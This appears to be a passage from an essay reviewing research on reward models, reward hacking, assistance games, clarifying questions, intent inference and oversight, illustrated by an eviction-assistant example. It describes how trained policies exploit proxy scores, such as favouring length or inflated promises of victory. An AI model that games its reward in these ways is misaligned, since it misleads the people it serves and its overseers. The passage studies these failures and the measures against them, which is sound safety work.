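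A Bayesian reward model assigns probabilities to many possible settings of the model instead of choosing one. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build one that computes its score from hidden features that can only add to it, and they assume in advance that most of these features contribute almost nothing. This design is meant to stop the model from relying on incidental features such as length. With 40,000 training examples, the method raised a small model's accuracy from 68.8% to 74.2% on held-out data of the same kind, and from 70.3% to 83.6% on a dataset from a different source. On a test whose worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

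Duan and colleagues also trained a chatbot with a larger version of the Bayesian model, and two experts compared its responses with the original chatbot's on 50 questions. They preferred the new chatbot's responses in 51% of the comparisons and the original's in 31%. This shows that the training helped, but not that it helped more than training with an ordinary reward model would have. The accuracy gains may also come more from ignoring incidental features than from representing uncertainty.

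*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found cases in which more conservative training on fixed data led to more reward hacking during later online training. Developers usually assume the opposite, that a policy trained to stay closer to its reference model will be safer when it later learns from new experience.

### Asking instead of guessing

In an assistance game, a person and a machine share the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a range of possible rewards and learns from what the person says and does. Since its payoff is the person's true reward and not their approval, it gains nothing by fooling them and has a reason to ask when it is unsure.

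Suppose a tenant tells an assistant to deal with an eviction notice but doesn't say whether to fight it or negotiate a move-out date. Sending the right letter is worth 1, sending the wrong one is worth −1, and making the tenant answer a question subtracts 0.1. If the assistant asks, it will send the right letter, so asking is worth 0.9.

| Situation | Value of acting now | Value of asking first | Better choice |
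|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant is 70% sure | 0.40 | 0.90 | Ask |
| It is 98% sure | 0.96 | 0.90 | Act |
| It is 98% sure, but the wrong letter is worth −20 | 0.58 | 0.90 | Ask |
| It is 70% sure, but the tenant can correct a draft at a cost of 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.90 | Act |

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that makes this comparison with a language model. REVOIR lists several things the user might mean and weighs them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, estimates how much better it could act after each answer, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

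One test of REVOIR used simulated cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate test with ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer clarifications in total when users could correct its answers afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions when allowed more reasoning, and seemed to use the extra reasoning to compose an answer. Both tests used language models as the users, and REVOIR looks only one question ahead.

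The best evidence from real people comes from the computer game Minecraft. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help players build houses without seeing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans they were following. The assistant predicted the house and the player's next moves, and used these predictions to plan its own moves. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the rest. Players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant also significantly reduced the number of building actions players had to take.

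In Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues could calculate the true reward by comparing the building with the plans. For chatbots, they suggest having a language model judge whether the conversation completed the user's task. That judge would be another value model, so training a chatbot this way would bring back the problems the assistance game was meant to avoid.

A more basic objection is that the machine learns from people through a model of how they behave, and if that model is wrong, the machine can become confident in a false conclusion. Suppose the assistant shows the tenant a series of drafts and assumes that a tenant who disliked one would object 90% of the time. It starts with even odds that the tenant approves of its plan. Each time the tenant doesn't object, the odds of approval rise tenfold, so after three drafts they are a thousand to one. The assistant would now send the letter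 without asking, even if a mistake were worth −20. But if the tenant never opened the drafts, their silence isn't evidence either way and the odds should still be even, yet the assistant would grow more certain with each further draft that drew no objection.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that this dependence is built into assistance games, because what a machine infers from one action depends on what it assumes the person would have done in every other case. Leike and colleagues add that the results depend on how good the machine's initial beliefs about the reward are. If those beliefs rule out what the person really wants, no answer can make the machine consider it again.

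Models of human behaviour can be badly wrong even in a game. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one to build almost optimally with some random variation, which is how people are commonly assumed to act. It completed 96% of a house in five minutes, while real players completed 42%. A model that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions completed 44% and predicted players' actions far better. A developer can therefore improve the human model by collecting data on real people, but if people behave differently in a new situation, the human model has to extrapolate too.

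### Learning the intent behind demonstrations

If a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush, the robot could learn to pack paintbrushes, things that look like paintbrushes, or art supplies. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to choose between such interpretations. The language model compares the demonstrations with other ways the robot could have moved in the same scene, and describes the intent that explains the difference, such as "pack art supplies". When new objects appear, the language model identifies which ones matter for that intent. GIFT then treats modelling clay, for example, as though it were the paintbrush, and applies the reward function it has already learned, without retraining.

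The robot had four tasks in simulation: carry a mug without taking liquid near electronics, sweep paper items away from a spill, pack a backpack with either art supplies or reading material, and store either valuables or electronics in a drawer. Amin and colleagues used more than 50 objects in total and tested the robot on objects it hadn't encountered in training. They compared GIFT with methods that matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or by asking a language model without giving it the intent.

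For each scene, the methods predicted which of two movements the person would prefer in 250 pairs. GIFT did best on all four tasks, beating the next-best method by 7% on the mug and spill tasks and by 20% on the backpack and drawer tasks. The other methods made predictable mistakes, such as confusing a toothbrush with a paintbrush when matching by description. On a real robot arm, GIFT favoured packing the clay and storing an iPhone, as the demonstrator would have wanted.

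In the simulations, a programmed reward generated the preferences, so these results show that GIFT can reduce extrapolation error when the demonstrations reflect a clear intent. They don't test whether people's demonstrations reflect what they value. Amin and colleagues also bound the error from treating a new object as an old one, but the bound assumes that objects alike under the inferred intent deserve similar rewards, which is false if that intent is wrong.

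Demonstrations with a paintbrush fit both "pack art supplies" and "set aside painting supplies", but modelling clay fits only the first. The language model chooses between them using general knowledge of what people tend to want, which amounts to a normative assumption. Unlike most reward models, GIFT writes its interpretation as a sentence that the person could read and correct. It doesn't yet prompt them to do so, and it can't abstain when its interpretation is uncertain, so it lacks the first of Armstrong's three components, recognising when a new situation calls for caution.

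### Combining unlike proxies

A developer could collect five kinds of evidence instead of training five reward models on the same ratings. Users know what they wanted from an answer but often not whether it is correct. Lawyers know the law but may overlook how much a tenant dreads going to court, and the result of a hearing depends partly on luck. An answer that promises victory may please the tenant at first, but it is much less likely to also satisfy a lawyer and still satisfy the tenant a month after the hearing. The hospital algorithm improved in this way when its manufacturer combined health with cost.

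The evidence for doing this with language models is thinner than for ensembles. Afrin and Shihab analyse a related problem, how to measure an error that all the judges share. A developer could compare the judges' scores with a lawyer's, but whenever the lawyer was wrong, all the judges would appear to share an error. A second source of scores, with errors unrelated to the lawyer's, would solve this. For each answer, the developer multiplies the judges' disagreement with the lawyer by their disagreement with the second source. When these products are averaged over many answers, the two sources' errors cancel and the judges' shared error remains. Afrin and Shihab say this is most credible when the sources work in different ways, as an exact checker and a separate judge do.

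Such outside sources are hard to find for the questions where developers most need them. When Afrin and Shihab used two judges from different model families as the sources, the judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended questions. Even in mathematics, where the answers were known, a guarantee based on this method and 80 pairs of answers was too loose to be useful. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a precise one would take about 100,000 pairs.

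The developer must also decide how to combine the proxies. Using the lowest score prevents an answer from being chosen because of one inflated score, but it also means that one unreliable proxy can rule out a good answer. In Afrin and Shihab's experiment with five reward models, no rule was reliably better than a plain average at picking correct answers. Those models were much more alike than a user, a lawyer and a court are, so more varied proxies may need a different rule. If the proxies disagree about what is good for a tenant, and not just about the facts, any rule for combining them includes a normative assumption about whose judgement counts for more.

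It also seems wise to keep at least one proxy out of training. If the policy trains on users' ratings, lawyers' reviews and tenants' later reports, it may learn to give answers that score well on all three without being good, and the developer will have no unused proxy left to check them with.

### How much evidence is enough

We need less evidence to rely on a value model in a music recommender than in a system that handles evictions, because the worst the recommender can do is play a bad song. Leike and colleagues make the same point by comparing music selection with cleaning a room. They add that a system is harder to align when its task is more complex or it can act in more ways, for instance through a web browser.

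If a good answer is worth 1 and a harmful one is worth −10, the system does more good than harm on average when fewer than about one answer in 11 is harmful. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that level, a developer needs about 33 random tests with no harmful answers. The number of tests needed is roughly three divided by the rate, so if a harmful answer is worth −1,000, the developer needs about 3,000. Each test has to use a judgement of harm that is more trustworthy than the proxy, such as a lawyer's review, so testing quickly becomes expensive as the stakes rise. An average also isn't the right standard if the harm falls mostly on a few people, as it did with Williams and colleagues' simulated vulnerable users.

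Relying on a value model requires less evidence when people can reverse its errors. In the table above, the assistant could act while 70% sure because the tenant could easily correct its draft, but 98% wasn't enough when a mistake would be very harmful. This works only if someone notices the mistake in time. A tenant can withdraw a badly worded letter but may not be able to recover a flat after missing a deadline. A person whose preferences a system has changed may also not want to reverse the change.

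A test on ordinary answers becomes less reliable as a policy optimises the score harder. If 1,000 ordinary answers include no overrated promise of victory, such promises could still make up about 0.3% of the chatbot's answers. A company that generated one answer to each question might accept that. But if it generated 160 and showed users the highest-scoring one, they could see such a promise up to 38% of the time. Afrin and Shihab prove that, under certain assumptions about the errors, the expected overestimate from picking the best of $K$ answers grows no faster than $\sqrt{\log K}$. This is slow, but they stress that if the search adapts to earlier scores, the result holds only if the judges stay accurate as the search adapts. A developer who trains a policy further therefore has to test its new answers rather than rely on tests of the old ones.

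A developer who can't gather enough evidence can limit what the system does. Leike and colleagues suggest blocking actions that could lead to unacceptable outcomes, since a system might incur even a large penalty to get a larger reward later. They also suggest splitting the system into one part that writes a plan and another that carries it out after a person has read and approved it. The eviction assistant, for example, would show the tenant its strategy before contacting the landlord. The approval would be good evidence only if the tenant, or someone advising them, could recognise a bad plan.
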